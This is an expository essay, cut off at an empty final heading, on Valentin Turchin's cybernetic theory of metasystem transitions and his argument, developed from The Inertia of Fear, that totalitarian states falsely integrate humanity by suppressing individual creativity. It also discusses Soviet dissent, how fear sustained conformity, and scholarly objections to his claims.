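# Valentin Turchin's argument that totalitarianism is a false integration of humanity

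## Metasystem transitions, superorganisms and Valentin Turchin

Valentin Turchin (1931–2010), a Soviet physicist and dissident, held that evolution advances when separate units join into a whole under a new level of control, and that humanity is now taking such a step as individuals join into societies. Totalitarian states, which seek to rule thought and culture as well as political conduct, impose this union by force. Turchin argued that this suppresses the individual creativity that further evolution needs, so in *The Phenomenon of Science* he called totalitarianism a "pseudosolution" to the problem of uniting people.

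Turchin trained as a theoretical physicist in Moscow and worked at a research institute in Obninsk until 1964, when he moved to the Institute of Applied Mathematics of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. There he turned to computing and designed Refal, a programming language that became widely used in the Soviet Union. In 1968 he wrote an essay against the remains of Stalinism for samizdat (uncensored writing that readers copied and passed on by hand), and his conflict with the state eventually ended his Soviet career. Loren Graham, the American historian of science who wrote the foreword to Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), reports that a leading Soviet publisher had accepted the manuscript and stopped its publication only because of Turchin's other activities. Columbia University Press published the book in New York the year Turchin emigrated to the United States, where he later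 taught computer science. Around 1990 he founded the Principia Cybernetica Project, a collaboration on evolutionary philosophy, with the systems scientists Cliff Joslyn and Francis Heylighen. The project's web pages restate much of his theory.

### What "control" means here

Turchin took his vocabulary from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. A cyberneticist studies how the parts of a system influence one another over time, and ignores what the parts are made of. In *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, the first chapter of the book, Turchin says the same analysis can cover a radar circuit, a computer program and the human nervous system. His comparison between organisms and societies depends on this focus on organization, which allows him to treat cells in a body and people in a society as two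 cases of one pattern.

The same chapter defines control as organization in time that serves a purpose. Control usually works through feedback: a system acts on its surroundings, and the resulting change affects what it does next. In *Hierarchical Structures*, Turchin illustrates this with an imaginary sea animal that does best in water at 16 °C. One nerve cell fires at a rate that varies with the water temperature. Another receives no outside input and fires steadily at the rate the first would reach at 16 °C. That stored rate is the animal's goal. An effector (a cell that sets off a muscle or gland) registers the difference between the two rates and makes the animal's shell expand or contract, so that it rises into warmer water or sinks into cooler water. The new temperature changes the first cell's rate, and the loop repeats.

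In a note on control for Principia Cybernetica, Turchin (1991) extended the term even further, to the relation between a language and a metalanguage used to describe it. People who study a language through a metalanguage end up classifying its sentences and constructing new ones. This changes the state of the language, which is enough for Turchin to call it control.

The concept does not exclude command either. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto, Part I*, Turchin and Joslyn (1990) define a will as an agency that chooses among possible actions, and say that it controls a system when the actions it chooses constrain the system's freedom. A dictator fits that definition. Turchin is not recommending strong government when he treats a new level of control as an advance in evolution, but readers cannot tell from the word "control" alone which kinds he would reject.

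### How a metasystem transition works

Turchin, in *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, starts from the observation that at every stage of evolution a living system has a "highest controlling device", the part that arose most recently and has the highest level of organization. The next stage comes about when such systems multiply and join into a single whole controlled by a new subsystem. The whole, made up of the original units (A1, A2, A3 and so on) and the new subsystem (X), is a metasystem in relation to the units, and the passage from separate units to this whole is a metasystem transition.

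A second form of the definition concerns activity instead of parts. If *a* is the activity of the top level before the transition, a new activity *b* appears afterwards that controls *a*. This form is useful when nobody knows the system's structure in detail, as with the brain. *The Metasystem Transition*, a Principia Cybernetica entry that Turchin wrote with Joslyn, expresses it as "control of A = A'". Turchin and Joslyn also allow a transition with only one unit, where nothing multiplies but a new control level still forms.

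Their standard example is the many-celled organism. A cell that can live on its own reproduces, and the copies, which may vary a little, stay together. At first the only control is whatever holds the cells together, and no separate organ exerts it. Then the cells begin to differ. In the hydra, a small water animal with a sac-like body, some nerve cells near the surface respond to touch, while others deeper among the muscle cells make them contract. A hydra that meets a needle squeezes itself into a tiny ball. These connections are direct, and most join neighbouring cells. In more complex animals, further nerve cells come in between, so a muscle can respond to the state of many sense cells at once. Cells form tissues, tissues form organs, and the nervous system regulates all of them together with chemical signals in the body's fluids.

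Turchin uses arithmetic to show the advantage of integration. Suppose an animal has *n* receptors (sense cells) and *n* effectors, connected in pairs, and each connection either passes a signal on or reverses it. The animal then has 2^n possible behaviors. If each effector can depend on the state of all the receptors, the number rises to 2^(n × 2^n). With three of each, the increase is from 8 to 16,777,216.

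Almost all of those ways of behaving would be useless to the animal, and with a hundred receptors and effectors, trial and error could never get through them all. Turchin's solution is hierarchy, in which a small combination that proves useful multiplies and becomes a building block for the next combination. Centralization by itself achieves nothing. Turchin remarks that if all the neurons formed "one senselessly confused clump", the system would be extremely centralized but have hardly any chance of surviving.

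There is a complication about the cells, which Turchin points out himself. He regards their joining as a change of structure only. A single cell can already react to a stimulus, and a body of many cells does the same thing with far greater scope. His main sequence therefore leaves out the many-celled body and counts new kinds of activity:

| Transition | What it adds | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
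| Control of position = movement | Parts of the cell that set it in motion | Cilia and flagella |
| Control of movement = irritability (simple reflex) | Motion that depends on the surroundings | The hydra's contraction at the touch of a needle |
| Control of irritability = complex reflex | A response that also depends on an internal goal | The sea animal that seeks water at 16 °C |
| Control of reflexes = associating | Learning from individual experience | A dog that salivates at a whistle after hearing it often at feeding time |
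| Control of associating = thinking | Combinations of ideas that experience never supplied | A person without a hammer who drives a nail with a bronze bust of Napoleon |
| Control of thinking = culture | Shared language and shared ways of thinking | Knowledge that one generation leaves to the next |

In *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, a sympathetic review, Joslyn (1986) objects to the last line of the table. He points out that a new level ought to appear after the units it controls, whereas mind and culture undoubtedly arose together. Other primates may even have a rudimentary culture of learned behaviour. This objection weakens the order of the table more than it weakens the claim that culture shapes thought.

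Joslyn also disliked Turchin's habit of writing about "Nature" as if it had tasks to perform. Graham insists in his foreword that Turchin sees no goals in evolution, only random variation and selection. Yet the book's last chapter refers repeatedly to a "plan of evolution", though a probabilistic one that rules out some outcomes without making any particular outcome certain. The difference matters for the political argument because selection alone guarantees only survival, and Turchin needs some standard for what counts as further development before he can call a form of society a dead end.

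### What happens to the units

His standard comes largely from an effect he finds in every transition. In the chapter on the origin of thought in *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin observes that something previously "fixed and uniquely determined by external conditions" becomes variable and open to trial and error. An animal that cannot learn reacts in the same way all its life. An animal that can learn changes its reactions with experience, but it connects only things it has met together. A human being can connect anything with anything. Turchin imagines a three-year-old who one day, for no apparent reason, associates the alarm clock with the teapot holder and feels an irresistible desire to rap one with the other. Most such associations lead nowhere, but a few turn out to be useful, and the surroundings could never have produced those directly.

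So a new level of control gives the level beneath it more room to vary. It also restricts that level, since the organism keeps some variants and drops others, but the organism needs a supply of variants to choose from. Applied to the last line of the table, the rule implies that culture should widen the range of what people think.

The units also multiply, which Turchin calls the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, "penultimate" because the units now stand just below the top. The beginnings of a control system form while there are still few units. Additional units then become useful to the whole, and their number grows quickly. Principia Cybernetica (1996) gives the examples of the nucleotides that code for proteins, which came to form molecules many thousands of units long, the cells of large animals, and human society. Turchin adds the human cerebral cortex, which stores associations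 and expanded once thinking could use them. Joslyn found the law thinly explained and guessed that an extra unit is no longer a disadvantage after the transition, so growth can run at full speed. The support for the law consists of cases that fit it.

The units specialize as they multiply. A cell that lives alone has to do everything for itself, but in a body it can do without much of that equipment because other cells do the work. Muscle cells and nerve cells become very good at one activity and lose the capacity for others. This makes the theory less comfortable to apply to people, since a person who can do only one thing, and only inside the system, has lost a good deal. Turchin knew that the anthill was a society of this kind.

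### Society as a super-being

Turchin regards human society as an ongoing metasystem transition in which the units are whole organisms. He thinks only the origin of life compares with it in importance. Before there were people, better brains came from natural selection over many generations. Now much of the trial and error happens far faster, in human heads.

He therefore describes society as a "super-being", which other writers call a superorganism. Its body is made up of all human bodies and everything people have made, such as clothing, dwellings, machines and books. Its physiology is that of all those people plus their culture. Language serves as its nervous system. It carries messages between people and lets them build models of the world that no brain could hold unaided. To illustrate the second use, Turchin imagines a scout from a primitive tribe who watches enemies go in and out of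 a cave. The scout bends a finger for each man who enters and straightens one for each who leaves. If 25 go in and 14 come out, an untrained mind loses track, but a scout with enough fingers or pebbles knows how many are waiting in ambush, even if he never tells anyone.

Turchin sees science as the same activity on a much larger scale. Scientists build models in mathematical and other symbols that could not exist in any individual mind outside a civilization, and he calls these models the "super-brain" of the super-being. The metaphor does not require a mind beyond human minds. Turchin says explicitly that no higher being is building society out of people, and that individuals have created everything society possesses.

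Turchin grants that an anthill is a single organism and a metasystem in relation to the individual ant, and that some ants cannot live outside their community. He still calls it a blind alley. Ants cooperate in the lowest functions of life, but there is no "contact among brains", no ant makes a new model of reality, and their integration leads to nothing further. Principia Cybernetica's *Social Evolution*, which Turchin wrote with Joslyn and Heylighen, describes human society as much less strongly integrated than insect societies but much more complex.

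Coercion does not disqualify a union under the definition either. The Principia Cybernetica entry on the metasystem transition lists an army of conscripts as a typical case. A totalitarian state could also meet the formal conditions, since it joins many units into one whole under a new level of control. Turchin can object to such a state, as he does to the anthill, that nothing new comes of the union. His case therefore rests on creative freedom, a person's capacity to produce ideas and actions that the existing system does not prescribe, and on whether a society can keep developing without it.

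Turchin warns that the idea of a super-being, in a vulgarized form, can easily lead to "the conception of a fascist-type totalitarian state", in which citizens are cells and the government is the brain. He replies that the possibility of vulgarizing a theory is no argument against its truth. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how people can belong to such a being and remain free. He returns to this problem in the book's last chapter with an argument about what cells keep when they join a body.

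## 1968–1977: how fear held Soviet society together after Stalin

Turchin's political argument is older than his book on evolution. He wrote the pamphlet *The Inertia of Fear* in autumn 1968, soon after Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia to stop its reforms. *Samizdat, Dec ’68* (1969), a survey in the underground bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events*, reported that the Soviet press unanimously approved the invasion. Some individual citizens protested, seven of them on Red Square. The Chronicle reproduced an open letter about those seven, *Red Square Demonstration* (1968), in which the translator Anatoly Yakobson wrote that since 1966 no arbitrary act by the authorities had passed without public protest. He called this the start of "self-liberation from the humiliation of fear". Turchin wrote about the much larger number of people who kept quiet.

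### From pamphlet to book

The Chronicle's editors listed the pamphlet in *News of samizdat* in February 1969 as a philosophical examination of contemporary society. In *Samizdat update, April 1970*, they called it "well-known" in a notice about a letter dated 19 March 1970. Turchin wrote the letter with the physicist Andrei Sakharov and the historian Roy Medvedev to Leonid Brezhnev, Alexei Kosygin and Nikolai Podgorny, the heads of the Party, the government and the state. The three men asked for a far-reaching democratization of social life and proposed that the leadership itself begin by announcing the need for it, so they were still treating the rulers as open to persuasion.

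In 1973 Turchin and the physicist Andrei Tverdokhlebov founded a Moscow group of Amnesty International, the London organization that campaigns for political prisoners. Some accounts date the group to 1974, when Amnesty's headquarters recognized it. Accounts of Turchin's dismissal differ more. The usual account is that he lost his laboratory after the pamphlet circulated, and his post at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in 1974. Joslyn says he worked at the Institute for the Design of Automated Construction Systems, and connects the dismissal with his defence of Sakharov and his work for Amnesty. Both accounts could be right if Turchin had changed institutes before 1974. Joslyn later worked closely with him, so he is probably more reliable on the institute's name.

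Meanwhile Turchin was turning the pamphlet into a book, *The Inertia of Fear: Socialism and Totalitarianism*. It is usually dated to 1976, and the Chronicle's *Samizdat Update, October 1976* lists a 250-page version from Moscow in that year. However, the first part was circulating earlier, because the editors had already summarized it in their *Samizdat Update, December 1975*. Turchin wrote in the introduction that he had rewritten the text so thoroughly that it was a new work, although it rested on the same ideas. Joslyn's statement that the book first appeared in 1968 therefore applies only to the pamphlet, and passages in the later editions may not date from that year.

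Khronika Press, an émigré publisher in New York, brought out the Russian text in 1977. Josephson (1983) gives the same date in his review of Guy Daniels's 1981 English translation. The 1978 date in some bibliographies refers to a second edition.

Turchin left the Soviet Union with his family in the same year. In *1977–2017*, his son Peter Turchin (2017) recalls that their first stop was Vienna. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station in Munich, then read the book to Soviet listeners in its series *Unpublished Works of Soviet Authors* (1977). The tenth part, broadcast on 9 December 1977, was on totalitarianism and the economy. Another instalment included a chapter titled "Cow philosophy, dogmatic pessimism and other theories". The reading ran to at least 27 programmes, according to the catalogue entry for *Unpublished works of Soviet authors* at the OSA Archivum in Budapest.

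### What Turchin meant by inertia

In physics, inertia is the tendency of a body to keep its state of rest or motion until a force changes it. Turchin applied the word to people who went on behaving cautiously after the mass arrests had stopped. Stalin died in 1953, and most survivors of his camps came home within a few years. Yet in the introduction that the Chronicle quoted, Turchin still described a fear that "is rooted in Stalinist times and fetters the initiative of society". The word "initiative" connects the pamphlet with his theory of evolution, in which development depends on people trying things that nobody has prescribed.

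The first part of the book, which runs to 104 pages in the 1981 English edition, is about totalitarianism. Its basic idea, according to the Chronicle's summary, is that Soviet totalitarianism "ends up in a static regime". Turchin supported this with examples, many from his own life, and with a long criticism of historical materialism, the Marxist doctrine that economic conditions determine the course of history.

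Feedback, an idea from Turchin's cybernetics, can explain how a static regime works. A society under mass terror changes violently, and the terror sooner or later reaches the officials who carry it out. A static regime makes small corrections instead. When someone departs from what the state expects, an official reacts, and other people see the reaction and adjust before anyone has to correct them. The regime can keep order this way without anyone planning, or even wanting, a return to the terror of 1937.

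Turchin listed among his main ideas that the intelligentsia, the educated professional class, was strong enough in principle to bring about democratic change, and that he was extremely critical of it as it was. He was also a gradualist, and wrote that critics should show a way out of "this dead end" rather than confront the ruling circles as a hostile force. Fear would therefore have to weaken among people who had good jobs to lose and could not expect a revolution to make the risk worthwhile.

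### How fear survives without mass terror

Memories of Stalin's rule do not fully explain the fear. The biologist Zhores Medvedev, Roy's twin brother, argued in The Spectator (1976) that the state put Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel on trial in 1966 to revive a fear that many people had forgotten. The two writers had published fiction abroad under false names. At first the trial had the opposite effect. Tens and even hundreds of people signed collective protests, including some who had publicly condemned the novelist Boris Pasternak a few years earlier for a lesser offence. This change in behaviour suggests that their fear depended on circumstances as well as on the past.

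After Stalin, the Soviet state kept people afraid partly by making punishment rare and hard to predict. In *Never Speak to Strangers and Other Writing from Russia*, a collection of his reports, David Satter, an American journalist who worked in Moscow at the time, describes how the KGB (the security police) suppressed dissent with as little violence as possible. It arrested some people and let many others emigrate, seemingly almost on a whim. Satter gives the example of Anatoly Shcharansky, whom the KGB arrested and who faced a charge of treason, and Turchin, who succeeded him as the dissidents' principal spokesman but received permission to leave for the United States. Satter could find no certain reason for the difference.

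A small amount of punishment deters more when it is unpredictable. If a physicist knows that he will lose one trip abroad for signing a petition, he can decide whether signing is worth it. If the same signature might lead to nothing at all, or to a labour camp, he has to take the camp into account. He may also avoid doing things that no law forbids, because he cannot tell which acts are dangerous. The police could add to this effect without arresting anyone, by inviting a person in for what they called a "prophylactic" chat. The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky mentions these chats in *The Stalinist void*, a chapter on the regime's secret documents.

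### Jobs and information

The state applied most of the pressure through employment. In December 1975 the Chronicle printed, next to its notice of Turchin's book, a summary of an essay by the physicist Yuri Orlov. He argued that when a state takes nearly all economic initiative for itself, it also takes nearly all political initiative. This happens because a person dismissed by one ministry cannot go to a competitor, which the state also owns. In August 1972, for example, the Lithuanian theatre director Jonas Jurašas told the Ministry of Culture that he would no longer mutilate his productions to suit the censors. He lost his job at once, according to an open letter that the Chronicle summarized in 1976. He could find no other work in his field and eventually emigrated.

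Even the most privileged people depended on the state in this way. On 17 September 1973 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, sent the leadership a memorandum about Sakharov (reprinted in ИГПИ's *Антология самиздата*, a 2005 Moscow anthology of samizdat and related documents). Andropov suggested that a member of the government meet Sakharov and threaten to take away his place in the Academy of Sciences and his title of Hero of Socialist Labour, which together brought him 800 roubles a month. The alternative was a job in Novosibirsk, Obninsk or another restricted city, away from foreign journalists. Andropov believed that Sakharov was very much afraid of losing these honours, but Sakharov went on criticizing the government for years.

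The director of the Academy's microbiology institute, A. A. Imshenetsky, reacted differently to the same kind of pressure. Sakharov had once asked him to sign an appeal for two people convicted over samizdat. According to a Party report of 4 September 1973 in the same anthology, Imshenetsky refused and then told the Academy's secretariat about the request. His disapproval may have been sincere, but a scientist who heard of the incident would still have learnt that even asking for a signature could be dangerous.

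Censorship kept people from learning facts about their country and, less obviously, what their neighbours thought. Bukovsky estimates in *The Stalinist void* that samizdat had millions of readers, who retyped articles and even whole books for one another. This is a participant's guess, and nobody could have counted them. Their number mattered less than it might have, because each reader knew only a few others. The authorities still understood the danger of samizdat. In *Przezwyciężenie kryzysu (1974–1975)*, the historian and dissident Lyudmila Alexeyeva writes that the arrests of 1972 and 1973 were meant to destroy a mechanism for spreading ideas and information that had slipped out of the state's control.

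### What an ideology does when people doubt it

Nobody knows how many Soviet citizens believed the official doctrine in the 1970s, because nobody could ask them freely. The writer Vadim Belotserkovsky (1975) was certain that workers and engineers subconsciously felt a profound antipathy to the regime, and perhaps even hated it, although propaganda might still cloud their conscious minds. There is good reason not to rely on his claim, because it is almost impossible to refute.

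Official ideology was useful whether or not people believed it, because it gave officials a standard by which a true statement could be an offence. Bukovsky explains in *What “They” Believed* that when officials accused dissidents of libelling Soviet reality, they were comparing the dissidents' statements with the picture of socialism drawn by the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, rather than with the facts. For example, the minutes of a Politburo meeting on 7 January 1974, in ИГПИ's anthology, record Brezhnev telling his colleagues that nobody had yet read Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, but that its contents were already known and it was a crude anti-Soviet lampoon.

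The doctrine also gave people stock sentences to repeat. In the summer of 1973 the newspapers ran a campaign against Sakharov, and on 31 August *Pravda* printed a letter in which 31 well-known writers endorsed an earlier condemnation by members of the Academy. The Party report of 4 September collected reactions from around the country. A blast-furnace worker in the Urals promised unanimous support for the Party's domestic and foreign policy, and a collective farmer in Belarus promised full support for the same policy and called Sakharov's voice the voice of a loner. When people speak in such formulas, a listener cannot tell believers from careerists or frightened people, so people with doubts cannot find others who share them.

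The report is poor evidence of public opinion, because Party committees chose the statements. In the published extracts, the only people who disagree with the official line thought a court had been too lenient with the dissidents Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin. The leaders who received the report were therefore not well placed to know what the country thought either.

Turchin believed that world-views play a leading part in social movements, so he criticized Marxism at length on scientific grounds, though many of his readers may have thought this unnecessary. If he was right, people who had stopped believing in the old ideology would still need another one before they could act together.

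### Why one person's silence keeps others silent

The last step is about numbers, illustrated here with a made-up example whose figures do not come from Turchin. The director of a laboratory asks each of its ten researchers to sign a letter against a colleague, and all ten privately object. The institute can spare only one person, so it will dismiss one of those who refuse, chosen at random.

A researcher who refuses alone is certain to lose his job. If five refuse, each runs a risk of one in five, and if all ten refuse, the risk is one in ten. Suppose each would accept a risk of at most one in five. Then each will refuse only if at least four others do. If nobody is refusing yet, all ten will sign, and the newspaper can truthfully report that the laboratory signed unanimously. But if all ten were already refusing, the risk would be low enough for them to continue. The same ten people, with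 the same opinions and courage, could therefore all sign or all refuse.

People are not equally brave, of course. Imagine now that one researcher will refuse whatever happens, a second needs one other person to refuse, a third needs two others, and so on up to the tenth, who needs all nine. The result is very sensitive to single individuals:

| The ten researchers | How many refuse |
|---|---|
| They need 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 others | 10 |
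| The one who needed two others now needs three | 2 |
| Someone who needs one other replaces the one who needed nobody | 0 |

In the first case, each refusal leads the next person to refuse. In the second, the chain stops after two refusals, although only one person has become slightly more cautious. In the third, the chain never begins. The sociologist Mark Granovetter applied the same kind of arithmetic to a crowd on the edge of a riot in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). This arithmetic explains why a state might gain a great deal by dismissing a few people or letting them emigrate, and why it might prefer signatures and a show of hands to secret ballots.

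The example depends on all ten researchers objecting. If only four of these equally cautious researchers objected, the risk for each could never fall below 25 per cent, and they would sign even if they knew about one another. Silence therefore does not prove that a majority secretly objects. The example also depends on the researchers being able to see who has refused. If they cannot, they have to guess how many have, and a press that prints only agreement will push their guess towards zero. Samizdat and foreign radio could raise it.

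Something similar happened at a congress of Georgian writers in April 1976. Zviad Gamsakhurdia, a delegate and dissident, complained in an essay summarized in the Chronicle that only one speaker, Revaz Dzhaparidze, had mentioned the suffering of the Georgian nation. The audience gave Dzhaparidze friendly applause. Applauding in a full hall carries little risk because it is hard to blame one person for it. The applause suggests that some of the silent delegates agreed with Dzhaparidze, though Gamsakhurdia was not a neutral observer.

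### Havel's greengrocer

The Czech playwright Václav Havel explained the same behaviour differently in his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978). His example is a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer has no interest in the slogan. He displays it because head office sent it with the vegetables, everyone displays such signs, and he could get into trouble if he refused. Havel remarks that the man would be embarrassed to display a sign saying he was afraid and therefore obedient. The noble words let him show obedience without admitting it, even to himself.

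People still fear punishment in this account, but their daily conformity depends mostly on ritual. Every window on the greengrocer's street has a sign like his, which puts pressure on the next shopkeeper to display one too. Havel therefore regards ordinary people as both victims and instruments of the system. If the greengrocer takes his sign down, he will lose his position as manager, and his children may not get into university. Most of the people who punish him will do so without conviction, to protect themselves as he did when he displayed the sign. His refusal is serious because it shows everyone that refusing is possible.

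Turchin's researcher knows that he is afraid, while Havel's greengrocer has arranged his life so that he seldom needs to notice his fear. When the danger decreases, people who are silent only because they weigh the risks should speak up right away, but people who follow a ritual may continue for a while out of habit, until someone breaks it in front of them. Most people probably weighed the risks and also followed rituals.

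### Does fear last?

Later research on Stalin's victims allows a partial test. *Stalin's Terror and the Long-Term Political Effects of Mass Repression* (2018), by Yuri Zhukov and Roya Talibova, combines millions of Soviet arrest records with local results from Russian elections between 2003 and 2012. Communities that had suffered more arrests under Stalin had lower turnout some seventy years later, and the pattern also appeared in Ukraine. Because the police may have concentrated on places that were already unusual, Zhukov and Talibova used the layout of the Soviet railways and the distance to the camps, which made it cheaper to arrest and transport people from some places than from others.

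The finding supports Turchin on one point, that repression can affect political behaviour long after it has stopped, and even after the state responsible has disappeared. But the railways also influenced where towns and industries grew, so they may have affected voting in other ways. Low turnout is also an ambiguous sign of fear. In the Soviet Union, frightened citizens voted because staying away attracted attention. After 1991 they could stay at home, but so could people who were merely disgusted with politics.

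The results of Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov are harder to reconcile with the idea of inertia. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (2019), they studied eight decades of political behaviour in Ukrainian communities that had suffered to different degrees in the famine of 1932–1933, which Stalin's grain seizures had caused or made far worse. The communities that had starved most were more loyal to Moscow than others when it could credibly threaten retribution, but opposed it more when the threat receded. Inertia would have kept them loyal even then. They seem to have remembered the famine, and to have acted on that memory differently depending on how dangerous opposition was at the time.

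This suggests a more limited version of Turchin's claim. Past terror may make a present threat more believable, so that a government whose people remember the terror can manage with fewer arrests. It still has to maintain the threat. The trial of 1966 and the arrests of 1972 and 1973 fit this version better than the idea that fear continues by itself.

Lev Gudkov, a sociologist at the Levada Center, a Russian polling organization, has a related explanation for Russia after 1991. His two-volume book *Возвратный тоталитаризм* (2022), or "Recurrent Totalitarianism", examines why Russian society failed to gain control over its rulers. The causes he examines include a tradition of state violence and a morality of accommodation, in which people learn to adapt to power and stop judging it. In an earlier article, *Окаменевший страх* (2013), or "Petrified Fear", Gudkov argued that scholars who saw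 Russia as halfway through a transition to democracy had overlooked the forces that resist change. The article's subtitle refers to the conservatism of institutional violence. On this view, fear persists because the institutions that produce it persist, and each generation learns it again from the police and the courts.

In *Recurrent totalitarianism and Russia's conservative shift* (2022), Gudkov reports from his polls that Russians more often approved than disapproved as their government became more authoritarian, but that discontent was widespread in 2005, from 2010 to 2013 and in 2018. Approval is difficult to interpret in such a country, because people may tell a pollster they approve out of fear, or sincerely because they have adapted well. The periods of discontent are easier to interpret, and they are evidence against constant fear.

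A more recent case closely resembles Turchin's static regime. In *The Surrender and Demise of the Post-Soviet Person*, the columnist Andrey Kolesnikov (2025) describes private clinics across Russia that stopped offering abortions before any official ordered them to, because they assumed someone would eventually come to close them down. This is one commentator's example, but it has the central feature of a static regime, which is that people correct their own behavior.

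### Initiative inside the system

Several scholars of everyday Soviet life object to the whole picture of a frightened and passive society. Sheila Fitzpatrick's *Everyday Stalinism* (1999) describes city dwellers who used petitions, patrons and connections to get by, even in the 1930s. Alena Ledeneva studied *blat*, the use of personal contacts to obtain scarce goods and services, in *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998) and found networks of mutual help in almost every part of life. Without these networks, the planned economy would have worked even worse.

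The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak goes further in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005). He rejects the idea that people either believed sincerely or pretended out of fear, and criticizes Havel for relying on it. He argues that young people in the 1970s and 1980s voted at Communist youth league meetings without paying attention to the content of the resolutions. Once they had voted as expected, they were free to spend their time on music, science, friendship and long conversations. Many of them thought dissidents were as odd as fanatical Communists. Fear explains little about such people, who did not feel that they were hiding anything.

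Turchin's own career supports the objection to some extent. He designed Refal and worked out much of his theory while employed by Soviet institutes, and other people retyped his pamphlet, so Soviet society cannot have crushed all initiative.

But the initiative that these scholars describe was mostly private, or at least unofficial. A network of friends could find medicine for a sick relative, but it could not found a newspaper or put up a candidate against the Party. By making shortages bearable, it may even have helped the system to last. Turchin wrote that fear "fetters" initiative, not that fear destroys it, and this weaker claim is compatible with a lively society below the level of politics. He would still have to show that ideas from below could not reach the institutions that needed them. Whether they could probably varied by field, since the Soviet Union in those years was publishing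 first-rate mathematics and ignoring its economists.

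## 1977–1981: why forced unity is not a real metasystem transition

Turchin thought that a society kept quiet by fear could not last for centuries, and fear alone does not explain why. He gave his reasons in the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, which he wrote around 1970 and published in 1977. *The Inertia of Fear and the Scientific Worldview*, the English edition of 1981, follows its part on totalitarianism with one on socialism and another titled "Totalitarianism or Socialism?". The shortest version of the argument is section 21 of Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which he and Joslyn dated October 1989 and which appeared in print the next year.

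Turchin favoured integration. The Chronicle of Current Events reported that he called his views socialist, though not Marxist. In a passage of the 1981 edition that Joslyn quotes, he defined socialism as a religion with "the integration of mankind" as its supreme goal. The Soviet state also claimed to have united its people, so he had to explain why its kind of unity was not the integration he meant.

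### The argument in steps

Turchin started from what he called the basic contradiction of social integration: culture cannot develop further unless people join into a larger whole, but it also needs free, creative personalities. Individualists respond by giving up the whole and treating society only as a way for people to coexist peacefully and gain private benefits. Turchin thought this was too little to hold a society together. He believed individualism had lived like a parasite on religions that disapproved of it, and that once those religions collapsed, individualism would provoke totalitarianism as a protest.

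Totalitarians give up the individual instead. They build a state hierarchy, usually under one person or a small group, and an ideology that every citizen must accept as a personal world-view. Citizens keep only the freedom they need to carry out instructions. Turchin's case against this can be set out as follows:

1. Human culture can go on developing only if people integrate further.
2. New things in culture come from the free creative acts of individuals.
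3. A totalitarian state integrates people by suppressing those acts.
4. It therefore takes on the outward form of a higher level of organization, but loses its source of new ideas and stagnates.
5. In an evolving world, whatever stops developing eventually perishes.
6. People should contribute to evolution, so they should reject totalitarianism and look for a kind of integration that keeps creative freedom.

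Turchin called the result a "pseudosolution" and "the abortion of social integration". "False metasystem transition" is a convenient description of it, but he does not use that phrase in the chapter or in the Manifesto.

In 1989 Turchin and Joslyn left out the attack on individualism and paired the two dangers. They argued that people reach "an evolutionary dead end" if they set themselves goals incompatible with integration, and another if integration suppresses their creative freedom, "as in totalitarianism".

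### Facts, definitions and values

The claim that humanity needs integration is mainly empirical, and some evidence supports a weaker version of it. In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the traditional fishing tools of ten island societies. The smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. This suggests that technology develops better when many people can learn from one another, but it does not show that anyone has to govern those people as a unit. Ten societies are also a small sample.

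Turchin's claim about creative acts is partly a definition. He says that creativity "always goes beyond the framework of the system", and that nothing people produce within an existing system of control is creative. The same action can be creative the first time and mechanical repetition later, once there are rules for it. If creative acts are those that the system does not prescribe, and a totalitarian state permits only what it prescribes, then such a state suppresses creativity by definition, and no fact about Soviet laboratories could count against this. To test whether totalitarian states suppress creativity, somebody would have to measure it separately, for example by counting the theorems, inventions or novels that other people take up.

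Turchin also had to explain why individuals matter among the three billion people then alive. He rejects the view that each person contributes one three-billionth to the result, arguing that such averages apply only to units that act independently. People influence one another, so a small difference can grow. His example is the old rhyme in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to an army's defeat. The argument shows that one person can have large effects, but not that those effects will be new or useful.

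Simultaneous discovery raises a different doubt. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, such as the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. Unless it closed a whole field, a state could apparently lose many gifted people without losing their discoveries, because others would make them.

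Even under Stalin, the Soviet state suppressed some sciences more than others. In August 1948 Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Soviet biologists could not openly teach or study genetics again until the mid-1960s. Officials prepared a similar conference on physics for 1949 but called it off, probably because they needed nuclear weapons.

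In his portrait of the "totalitarian person", Turchin imagines a scientist who is full of curiosity but loses it whenever he approaches certain aspects of life. Turchin's argument requires that restrictions on forbidden subjects eventually hold back work on the permitted ones. This is plausible for restrictions on genetics, which farmers and doctors need, and on the study of society, which a government needs in order to notice its own mistakes. It is less obvious that restricting poetry would have this effect, even if readers lost a great deal.

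Turchin's prediction of stagnation is empirical, but he gives it no date. He writes that totalitarianism is "doomed to rot and decay". A defender of the Soviet Union in 1977 could have answered with figures from the same chapter, where Turchin reports that the number of people working in science doubled every 15 years in Western Europe, every 10 in the United States and every 7 in the Soviet Union. A count of scientists is a poor measure of new ideas, but the figures show how long a state can look healthy by the usual measures.

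Turchin acknowledges the value judgment in his argument. He says science cannot answer the question "What must be done?" unless someone has already chosen a goal. His own goal is to contribute constructively to the evolution of the universe. He expects people to adopt it because they are mortal and want something of themselves to last, but he admits that logic cannot compel them to do so.

If totalitarianism is wrong because it is sterile, then a state that shot its opponents but kept its laboratories inventive would not be wrong on those grounds. Turchin, who helped found an Amnesty group, surely had other reasons to condemn such a state. His evolutionary argument can add to the ordinary moral case against tyranny but cannot replace it.

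### What cells keep when they join a body

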